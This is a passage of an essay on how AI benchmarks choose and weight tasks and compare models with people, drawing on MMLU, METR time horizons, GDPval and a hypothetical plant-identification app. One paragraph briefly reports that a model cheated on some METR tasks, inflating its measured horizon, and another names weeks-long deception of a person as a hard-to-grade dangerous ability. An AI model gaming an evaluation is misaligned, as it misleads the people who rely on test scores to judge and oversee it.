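| Every subject equal | 50.5% | 52.1% |

The lawyer wins if every question counts equally but loses if every subject does. The result is a tie when law has 2/(20 + 2), or about 9%, of the total weight, which is between its shares under those two methods. MMLU's own scoring program pools the questions, so each subject's weight depends on how many questions the students found for it.

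Only the law score would help someone with a legal problem, and the lawyer leads on it by 20 points. The average on a broad exam hides this advantage because people specialise and models mostly don't. Overall scores are fair evidence that a model knows something about more subjects than any person does, but poor evidence that it knows more about any one subject than the people who work in it.

### Tasks that a program can check

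Most agent benchmarks need a program that can decide whether the agent succeeded. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes a bug in real software, and tests check the fix. In τ²-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, shop or telephone company, and a program compares the company's final records with the correct ones. The usual score is the share of tasks completed, with each task counting equally. Because this score measures the agent against the correct result, it can look like a comparison with people even if no person has tried the tasks.

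Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, define a valid task as one that, among other things, can be checked automatically. They also want tasks to separate strong agents from weak ones and to cover different patterns of tool use. They note that coverage has received the least attention. Task writers usually write a story first and then work out which tools the agent needs, so the combinations of tools depend on which stories they thought of.

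Keren and colleagues reversed the process. They had a program generate many plausible sequences of tools, picked a varied selection and wrote tasks around them. The new test has more than twice as many different combinations of tools as τ²-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, completed 82% to 94% of the original tasks but only 28% to 61% of the new ones.

It is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from better coverage, because the researchers also made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. Any of these changes would lower the score even with the old combinations of tools. As with ImageNet's dog breeds, the test's coverage and difficulty changed together.

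A program may also check only part of the job. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examines all 25 public tasks of one type in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In one, the agent has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list, so a script that uploads invented users passes.

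In 13 of the 25 tasks, a result with wrong data could pass every test. This doesn't show how often models make such mistakes, so we can't use it to estimate how inflated the published scores are. A person who invented the users while doing the same job would be in trouble with their employer. Researchers who compare a model's pass rate with human work that a colleague has checked are therefore judging the two by different standards.

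### Which work the benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues studied how well agent benchmarks match the work people do for a living. They used O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their activities, and had a language model assign each task to fields and skills. Two people checked a sample of 90 tasks and agreed with about 90% of the assignments.

Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Some other fields involve mostly digital work but hardly appear:

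| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. They rarely covered dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

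These figures count a famous benchmark and an obscure one equally if they have the same number of tasks, so they may not accurately reflect what developers pay attention to. Good software skills can also help an agent in other fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so some emphasis on programming makes sense. But a manager who wants to know whether an agent could do her job would learn little from a list in which only one task in seventy involves management.

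Coverage can look broader when measured by how many kinds of work a benchmark touches. The tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues touched 35 of O\*NET's 41 general work activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found that they covered only 24, leaving out physical and managerial ones. The two studies used different benchmarks and assigned them differently, which is probably enough to explain the disagreement.

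Even 24 may be too many. The second study lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including MMLU, several of its variants and a test of truthfulness. A multiple-choice question about nursing is related to patient care, but answering it correctly doesn't show that someone could look after a patient. The only benchmarks the study lists under developing objectives and strategies are a test of professional tasks and the bar exam.

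Scores by occupation have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives AI a score of 0.88 for economists, but its questions cover only 2 of the 10 activities it lists as relevant to that job. If all ten counted equally, AI's score for the whole job could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.98. Hua and colleagues point out that a benchmark can be named after an occupation but test only a small part of it.

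Another approach starts from what people want a model to do. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches about 70,000 test questions, from more than 20 collections of benchmarks, for matches to a need stated in ordinary words. Among the 20 best matches for each request, 89% were at least partly relevant for academic topics such as law or marketing, 84% for broad skills such as creative writing, and 56% for practical requests such as tips for winter gardening.

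The academic topics had an advantage because they came from the subject lists of existing benchmarks. Practical requests are also narrower and so harder to match. Still, randomly chosen questions show a similar difference, with 30% relevant to an academic topic and under 5% to a practical request. The existing tests are much less useful to someone who wants help with a garden than to someone who wants to know how a model does in school subjects.

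Small changes in the request also mattered. When Diddee and colleagues replaced "programming in Python" with "programming in Go", the number of relevant questions fell sharply. A high score for "programming" may mostly reflect performance on Python, just as ImageNet's score for animals largely reflects performance on dogs.

### Ordering tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, orders tasks by length rather than dividing them into fields. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that it will succeed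 half the time.

METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls with length. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is only half an hour. Two agents with the same headline figure can therefore differ a lot in how far a user can rely on them.

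The human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They work under much the same conditions as the agent and know nothing about the project beforehand. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks someone familiar with the project would often be faster. Only successful attempts count towards the time, so people succeed by definition. The horizon therefore measures which human tasks an agent can do, but includes no human success rate that an agent could exceed.

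METR's weighting addresses one of ImageNet's problems. It groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so sixteen versions of the same puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks. If ImageNet used the same weighting, with its 118 dog breeds as one family and every other class as its own family, the dogs' weight would fall from 11.8% to about 1.2%.

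Weighting the tasks on the list can't make up for work that isn't on it, however. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a program can check. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Even within the list, a task's length doesn't fully predict whether a model will succeed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at a third, never at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of two-hour tasks could have given it a much higher or lower score.

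The choice of tasks can substantially change the estimated horizons. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its list, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of the much older GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and random variation, and thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The earlier and later estimates mostly lie within each other's margins of error, so the general trend holds, although its exact pace depends on which tasks are included.

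Long tasks are a particular weakness because they are expensive to make and to time. The revised list had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had done only five of them, so METR used estimated times for the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

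The scoring rule can matter more than the margin of error. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks in June 2026. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these measurements reliable.

In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, even a large error in the estimate of current task length would correspond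 to only a few months of progress.

### Dropping tasks that are hard to grade

Wang and colleagues suspect that benchmark makers choose fields mainly for convenience, since programming tasks are easy to state and check. They infer this from which fields the benchmarks cover and did not ask the makers, but the explanation fits Keren and colleagues' requirement that a program be able to check a task's result. That requirement rules out much of what managers, teachers and negotiators do, regardless of its importance.

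Checkable tasks could favour models however narrow the tasks are. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this has worked well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. Models have therefore had the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to put in a test. On ImageNet, fine categories favoured the side with more training at that level, and checkable tasks may likewise favour agents.

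The November update supports this, because METR added work that requires judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work too. According to Newsroom America, models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier they were clearly below it.

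*EuroExec* (2026) found a large human lead in another field that is hard to grade. Human experts spent more than 4,000 hours judging answers to 413 questions about decisions that European executives face. Under a fairly generous threshold for counting a question as solved, the best of six models solved about half, while human experts solved over 90%. The graders may share the human experts' idea of a good answer, which could make the gap look wider than it is. Models have also improved since.

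In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six more recent models on work from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, did the work as well as Epoch expects of its employees.

The mix of tasks can have a large effect on an overall score. If a model leads people by 10 points on checkable tasks and trails them by 40 on tasks that need judgement, people score higher overall when judgement tasks make up more than a fifth of the test. A benchmark with only checkable tasks would show the model ahead by 10 points.

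Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original list. Grading may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks on METR's list are easier as well as more checkable, and real tasks also tend to depend on knowledge of the company. A fair test of the effect of grading would compare checkable and uncheckable tasks that take people equally long and need equally little background.

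### Dropping tasks that are too easy

Test makers also remove questions that no longer distinguish between models. How this affects comparisons with people depends on whose success they use to decide what is too easy. Suppose that, of 100 everyday tasks, a person and a model can both do 88, only the person can do 7, only the model can do 2, and neither can do 3.

| Tasks removed | Tasks left | Person | Model |
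|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Those that both can do | 12 | 58% | 17% |
| Those that the model can do | 10 | 70% | 0% |
| Those that the person can do | 5 | 0% | 40% |

Removing the tasks that both the person and the model can do widens the gap between their scores from 5 points to more than 40, although neither's abilities have changed. Removing the tasks the model can do reduces its score to zero, and removing the tasks the person can do puts the model ahead.

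Humanity's Last Exam tested each proposed question on leading models and rejected those they answered correctly before review. The low scores at the exam's launch were therefore partly a result of this filtering. Later models weren't used in the filtering, so their scores are better evidence of what they know, though still only about questions that earlier models got wrong.

An exam for experts also resembles the last row, because its makers have little reason to include questions that any adult could answer, such as which way up to hold a cup. If models do well on expert questions but occasionally fail at something any child can do, such exams will record only the successes.

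### Lists made to rank models or to warn

The people who make these lists could reply that they never tried to sample ordinary life. Ranking models requires tasks on which they differ, and a thousand questions that every model can answer would waste money. Humanity's Last Exam presents itself as a measure of the gap between AI and human experts on "closed-ended academic tasks", to be used alongside tests of more open-ended work. The exam is well suited to that narrow purpose.

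The reply is even stronger for tests of dangerous abilities. METR prioritizes evaluations that help people assess the risks of AI acting on its own, and its November update concerns abilities that could speed up AI research. A model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous even if it is bad at everyday tasks, so adding those tasks to the test would only make the danger harder to see. An overall average is of little use here, because a model that can do one dangerous task out of fifty would score 2%.

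A list made for ranking models still has to put them in an order that holds for the reader's intended use. Diddee and colleagues found that models at the top of one multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when the questions on Hinduism came from another benchmark with a different format. A buyer who chooses a model to write legal letters because it won a programming benchmark is relying on a ranking that nobody has tested for that job.

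The purpose of a task list also gets lost when its results are reported elsewhere. METR says plainly that an 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found that people often misread the original chart. Faisal's headline is that AI can finish "a week's worth of human work", with no mention of what kind of work. The headline adds that AI fails at judgement, which makes it more careful than most claims about ImageNet were in 2015.

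A narrow list can also be an unreliable warning of dangerous abilities. Research on AI involves choosing which questions to pursue as well as writing code, so a list made only of coding tasks could suggest too early that AI can do this research. It could also miss a dangerous ability that is hard to grade, such as deceiving a person over several weeks. METR's new judgement tasks address part of this problem, but Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

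## Choosing tasks that reflect what people care about

The argument's last premise is that readers treat a test score as a measure of a broad ability, one for which the test's fine distinctions matter little. Test makers can't control what readers infer, but they can decide which inference they want to support and design the test around it. ImageNet was built before it was used to make claims about people.

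Starting from the claim involves six decisions:

1. State the claim that the comparison should support.
2. Define the occasions it covers, including who needs an answer and what they have to go on.
3. Choose the level of the categories.
4. Set the weight of each group of occasions.
5. Choose the people to compare the model with.
6. Report results by group, with the break-even share at which people and the model tie.

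Casual walkers and botanists might use a hypothetical app on the same hill to identify what they see, but each group would learn very little about the app from a test suited to the other.

### The claim and the occasions

For walkers, the company might claim that the app can identify more of the things they wonder about than they could with a pocket guide. For botanists, it might claim that the app can identify the plants on a survey plot to species as reliably as a field botanist. Neither claim would justify advertising that AI recognises nature better than people do.

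To find the situations that the first claim covers, the company could ask a few hundred walkers to photograph whatever makes them curious, on their own phones and in every season. Many of the pictures would be bad, showing distant birds or half-eaten leaves. That is a good reason to use them, since new photographs of the same classes changed the human-AI comparison on ImageNet more than excluding the dog classes did.

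Walkers don't ask an app what a cow is, so a sample of their questions leaves out most of the things they recognise without help. That sample is fine for testing how well the app answers questions, but using it to compare the app with walkers at recognising the countryside would be unfair to the walkers. Walkers also don't ask about a tick they haven't noticed, so the company has to add hazards they should have asked about.

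Few benchmark makers explain their choices this fully. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how well their makers had established construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed these down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read what remained. Some of the results were:

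| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Drew at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the reviewed papers used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that AI companies publish without peer review, including some of the best-known ones.

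Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers. They say makers should define the ability they want to test and measure its parts separately, test only that ability, and choose tasks that represent its whole range. Makers should also acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, check whether models have already seen the questions, compare models with proper statistics, study the mistakes, and justify their claim about what the test measures.

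Some of this advice is easy to apply to the app. If walkers lose marks for misspelling "rhododendron", the test partly measures spelling. Choosing representative tasks is harder, because the makers still have to decide what the tasks should represent. A random sample from a list of local plant species represents the list, but it gives an orchid seen once in ten years the same weight as the dandelion.

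### Asking people which level they want

The simplest way to find the right level is to show photographs to the intended users and ask what is in them, as Rosch and colleagues did with students in 1976. An app for walkers needs answers from walkers, since birdwatchers would give narrower names.

Asking people about thousands of classes is expensive, and in 2013 Vicente Ordonez and others worked out how to predict the answers. They called the everyday name for a thing its entry-level category. A label such as "grampus griseus", the scientific name of a kind of dolphin, has a series of broader words above it in WordNet. For a narrow label v, one of their methods picks the word w with the highest value of

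φ(w) − λψ(w, v),

where φ measures how common w is in web text, ψ is its distance from v in the hierarchy, and λ sets how much that distance counts. If λ is very large, the label stays as it is. If λ is zero, the most common word wins, however vague it is. Somewhere between the two, "grampus griseus" becomes "dolphin". The method needs names from real people to set λ, and it can go wrong when a word is common for some other reason. "Crane" is a common word partly because of building sites.

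Other researchers have built picture collections around everyday words from the start. THINGS, which Martin Hebart and others published in 2019, covers 1,854 objects that people can picture and name. Ecoset, from 2021, has 565 categories, which its makers chose because they are concrete and common in everyday language. Ahn and colleagues, who tested their networks on pictures from THINGS, describe ImageNet's labels as suitable for training a dog-breed expert but very unlike the categories an average person uses.

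These collections largely solve the problem of how specific the categories should be, but not how much each one should count. THINGS includes both "aardvark" and "car", and a test that counted every object equally would treat the two as equally important to recognise.

Everyday names are also a limited guide for the app, because they are words people already know, and someone who asks an app for help wants a word they don't have. A walker who would call something a "mushroom" may badly want to know whether it is a death cap. The company therefore has to ask which answer people want.

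Chang, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, asked a question of this kind. Fifty people looked at 100 photographs of birds each. For each photograph, they were told that it showed a bird and chose which label defined it further:

| Choice | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Species | 36.4% |
| Family | 30.4% |
| Order | 29.2% |
| None of these | 4% |

Species was the most popular level, but almost 60% of the choices were for something broader. People who knew more about birds tended to choose narrower labels. (The paper's introduction describes the 36.4% as choices for a single label over several, but its table of results shows that it is the share for species.)

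These percentages don't show what the public wants. The researchers picked the 50 participants from a group of 200 to get a good spread of expertise, so they included more bird experts than a random sample would. "Bird" wasn't an option, so nobody could say that "bird" was enough. The broader labels also seem to have been scientific names such as "Passeriformes", and someone who would have liked "duck" might not have wanted "Anseriformes".

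Chang and colleagues then asked whether people had felt the impulse to choose more than one label. Most had, whichever level they had picked, and the experts had in close to 80% of cases. Saying yes to such a question takes no effort, so the answers probably exaggerate the demand for multiple labels. Still, an app can easily answer "a duck, probably a teal", so the company doesn't have to choose one level for everybody.

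For the walkers' test, the company could show people their own photographs with correct answers in ordinary words, such as "a bird", "a duck" and "a teal", and ask which would have satisfied them. They might accept "beetle" for a beetle but want "heron" for a heron and the exact species for any berry a child might eat, so the level of detail required can differ between items. A more precise answer should also count as correct if walkers can understand it, but the scientific name "Anas crecca" is of little use to someone who wanted "teal".

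The same question applies to broad words such as "coding" in tests of language models. Diddee and colleagues point out that one person may mean Python syntax, while another means running many processes at once in Go. Their search tool is a bit like free naming, because people describe the task in their own words.

### Where the weights can come from

Suppose a share fᵢ of all occasions belongs to group i, and a mistake in that group has a cost cᵢ. If the aim is to compare the total cost of mistakes, the group's weight should be

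wᵢ = fᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼcⱼ.

If every mistake is equally bad, the weights are the frequencies. The formula assumes that all mistakes within a group are equally bad, which is often false. Mistaking a death cap for an edible mushroom can kill someone, while the opposite mistake only wastes food.

Frequencies are easier to measure than costs, but they depend heavily on where researchers look. In February 2025, Anthropic published a study that matched conversations with its model Claude to the occupational tasks in O\*NET. About 37% belonged to computing and mathematical occupations. That September, a study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and academic economists found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming, and more than 70% had nothing to do with work. The studies used different categories, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. The two products also had different users. A test designer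 who wants to weight programming by how often people ask for it could therefore justify giving it anywhere from about 4% to about 37% of the test.

People may not use AI for the tasks they say they want it to do. Yijia Shao and others at Stanford asked 1,500 workers in 2025 which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for little more than 1% of conversations with Claude. Perhaps those workers hadn't tried Claude, or had tried it and found it didn't help. Either way, weighting tasks by usage would give very little weight to the work of the people who said they most wanted help.

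People asked to state their priorities can say that everything matters. The company could prevent this by giving each walker 100 points to divide among flowers, birds, hazards and so on.

Stakes are the hardest to put into numbers, because someone has to decide how many misnamed flowers are as bad as one missed adder. But the company doesn't need an exact answer. It can calculate the number of flowers at which the result of the comparison would reverse, and let readers judge whether a missed adder is worse than that.

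### Weighting by economic value

Paid work has a price, so economic value looks like a more objective source of weights. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used it in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60% of the tasks were digital. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point.

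Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and each takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison typically took more than an hour.

GDPval uses wages and GDP to choose occupations, but not to weight them. Its main results come from a smaller set of 220 tasks, five for every occupation, so an audio technician's work counts as much as a software developer's, although there are far more software developers and their total wages are much higher. ImageNet used the same class-balanced sampling. Anyone with the results for each occupation could reweight them by wages.

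In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, so 50% would not mean that the model and the expert were equal. The expert's work was better than GPT-5.5's in the remaining 15.1% of comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless at least about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

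That is strong evidence about work that a person can do alone on a computer from complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that require talking to people, using a company's own software or drawing on a lot of unwritten knowledge. They also gave the models the full context, and found that models did worse with less. In an office, working out what a manager wants can take much of the seven hours.

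Later reports often omit the comparison with people. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) rates models on the GDPval tasks only against one another. In November, *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, had Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 1866 points, on a scale that sets one DeepSeek model at 1600. On the usual version of such scales, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. The ranking uses GDPval's tasks but includes no human professionals, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 does the work better than people do, which is the kind of claim GDPval was designed to support.

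Economic value can also mean different things. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against choosing fields by their share of GDP, because most of the early revenue from AI will come from a few fields that can afford the best models. Their test covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and eight other fields, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out.

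Their choice makes sense for an investor who wants to know where AI companies will earn money, but it would be a poor guide for a town council, whose own work isn't on the list. Weighting tasks by wages has a related problem, since it gives no weight to unpaid work such as looking after a parent, and little to badly paid work that many people depend on.

### Results for walkers and botanists

The people in a comparison should be the ones who would do the job without the model. For the walkers' claim, that means walkers with a pocket guide. For the survey, it means field botanists with their usual books and a hand lens. Suppose the company tests the app against walkers, with hazards such as adders, ticks and poisonous fungi in a group of their own:

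| Group | Share of questions | Walkers with a guide | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 70% | 60% right | 85% right |
| Animals | 25% | 80% right | 70% right |
| Hazards | 5% | 90% right | 75% right |

The walkers do better on animals because they can watch a bird fly and hear it sing, while the app has one blurred photograph. They do well on hazards because the guide has a page of warnings. The overall result depends on where the weights come from:

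| Source of the weights | Plants | Animals | Hazards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species in the guide | 88% | 10% | 2% | App leads by 21 points |
| How often walkers ask | 70% | 25% | 5% | App leads by 14 points |
| Every group equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | Tie |
| What walkers say matters | 25% | 35% | 40% | Walkers lead by 3 points |
| Frequency, with hazard mistakes costing 50 times as much | 20% | 7% | 72% | Walkers lead by 7 points |

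Counting species, which is closest to what ImageNet did, gives the app its largest lead. If plants and animals keep their usual proportions, the break-even share for hazards is about 51%. This is equivalent to treating a mistake about a hazard as 20 times as bad as any other mistake. Most people would find that ratio easier to think about than the share. Someone who considers a missed adder more than 20 times as bad as a misnamed daisy should prefer the guide.

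The company has to set the weights before it sees these results. Otherwise it can try all five rows and publish the one it prefers.

The results by group are more useful than any of the averages, because a walker can use the app for flowers and the guide for fungi. Readers can also apply their own weights to them. Shankar and colleagues similarly recommended separate ImageNet scores for dogs, other animals and inanimate objects, mostly because of problems with the answer key. Wrong and ambiguous labels matter less for the objects, on which the people tested could score above 99%. But a photograph may not be enough to tell some similar dog breeds apart, since the dog may be a mixture of two.

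A model that ranks first overall can be weak at the tasks a particular reader cares about. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall but, according to the subtitle, is bad at software engineering. A company choosing a model for programming should look at the software engineering results.

Reporting by group requires enough items in every group. If the company drew 400 questions at random, about 20 would involve hazards, and a score of 75% on those would have a margin of error of roughly 19 points. With 200 pictures of hazards, the margin would be about 6 points. The company can include the extra pictures and still give hazards a weight of 5% in the average. Testing an equal number of items per class is therefore harmless, and often sensible, as long as the number of items doesn't also determine each class's weight.

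The botanists need another test. It covers only plants, the answer has to be the species, and the pictures come from survey plots, where many plants aren't in flower. Suppose these are the results:

| Group | Share of survey records | Botanists | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in flower | 60% | 98% right | 90% right |
| Grasses, sedges and plants not in flower | 40% | 85% right | 50% right |

The botanists lead by about 19 points overall. They lead in both groups, so no mix of the two would produce a tie. The test should also record how often each side declines to name a species, because "A sedge, species uncertain" is an acceptable survey entry, while a confident wrong name may stay in the records for decades.

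The same app can therefore answer most of walkers' questions better than they can with a guide, but do much worse than botanists at a survey. A single "human level" for recognising plants and animals would have hidden both results.

### Checking whether the score predicts anything

A carefully chosen list of tasks may still fail to measure what people care about. One check is whether the scores predict something outside the test, such as whether walkers keep using the app.

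OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) used GDPval to test whether business departments started using advanced models more when a new model had improved at their kind of work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), the correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, which would explain about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With so few departments, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the study is weak evidence that GDPval predicts use at all.

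A weak correlation wouldn't prove that the tasks were badly chosen, either. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity seems small so far. Companies may take years to reorganise around a tool that already works. The hiking app's company could check more directly by following some walkers for a season and comparing the app's test score with how often it was right on their walks.

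### What a test built this way can miss

Weighting by frequency can hide rare but serious failures. Weighting by stakes as well only partly solves this, because in any average, a high score on daisies can still offset a low score on poisonous fungi. A minimum score for hazards prevents that. For example, the company could decide not to recommend the app to walkers until it recognises at least as many hazards as they do with the guide.

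Usage records also leave out anything people don't already ask of AI. Patwardhan and colleagues call usage data a lagging indicator and give this as a reason for testing models on work directly. Records of paid use would be even narrower. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found from card payments that about 2.9% of US consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, and that younger and richer people were the most likely to pay.

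What people ask AI to do also changes quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. The share of individual users who had given it a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during 2026. The number of users grew fastest among people who weren't software developers. Task weights based on January's usage records would have been badly out of date by the summer. A sample of what people do all day, with or without AI, would stay accurate for longer.

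Models soon solve everyday tasks too. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test by Mercor, a company that sells experts' work to AI developers. Twelve junior accountants did simplified, clearly defined accounting tasks and scored about 37% on average. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored less than that. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had succeeded in all 20 attempts at four of the tasks, each in under ten minutes.

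Such a test can no longer rank the best models, but its result still answers the question about accountants and those tasks. Developers who need to rank models can use a harder test such as GDPx. But if they replaced the easy tasks with hard ones and kept the old claim, a low score on unusually hard accounting would wrongly suggest that models can't do ordinary accounting. Four simplified tasks are a small part of an accountant's job, so even a perfect score wouldn't answer most of the original question.

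The most interesting objection is that lists based on human categories may hide what machines do well. If walkers are satisfied with "grass", an app that can tell forty grasses apart gets no credit for it on their test. The company could report this ability separately and leave it out of the score for walkers. Ceasing to measure it would be a mistake, because people may start to want more specific answers once they know they can get them. For example, Codex's users had little reason to hand over a full day's work before an agent could do it.

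The company may still want to train the app on fine labels even if the test uses only coarse ones, because an app that answers "duck" may be right more often if it has learned to tell a teal from a wigeon. When Chang and colleagues trained a network on bird families as well as orders, it got better at recognising the orders. Giving more weight to the orders made it worse at recognising the families.
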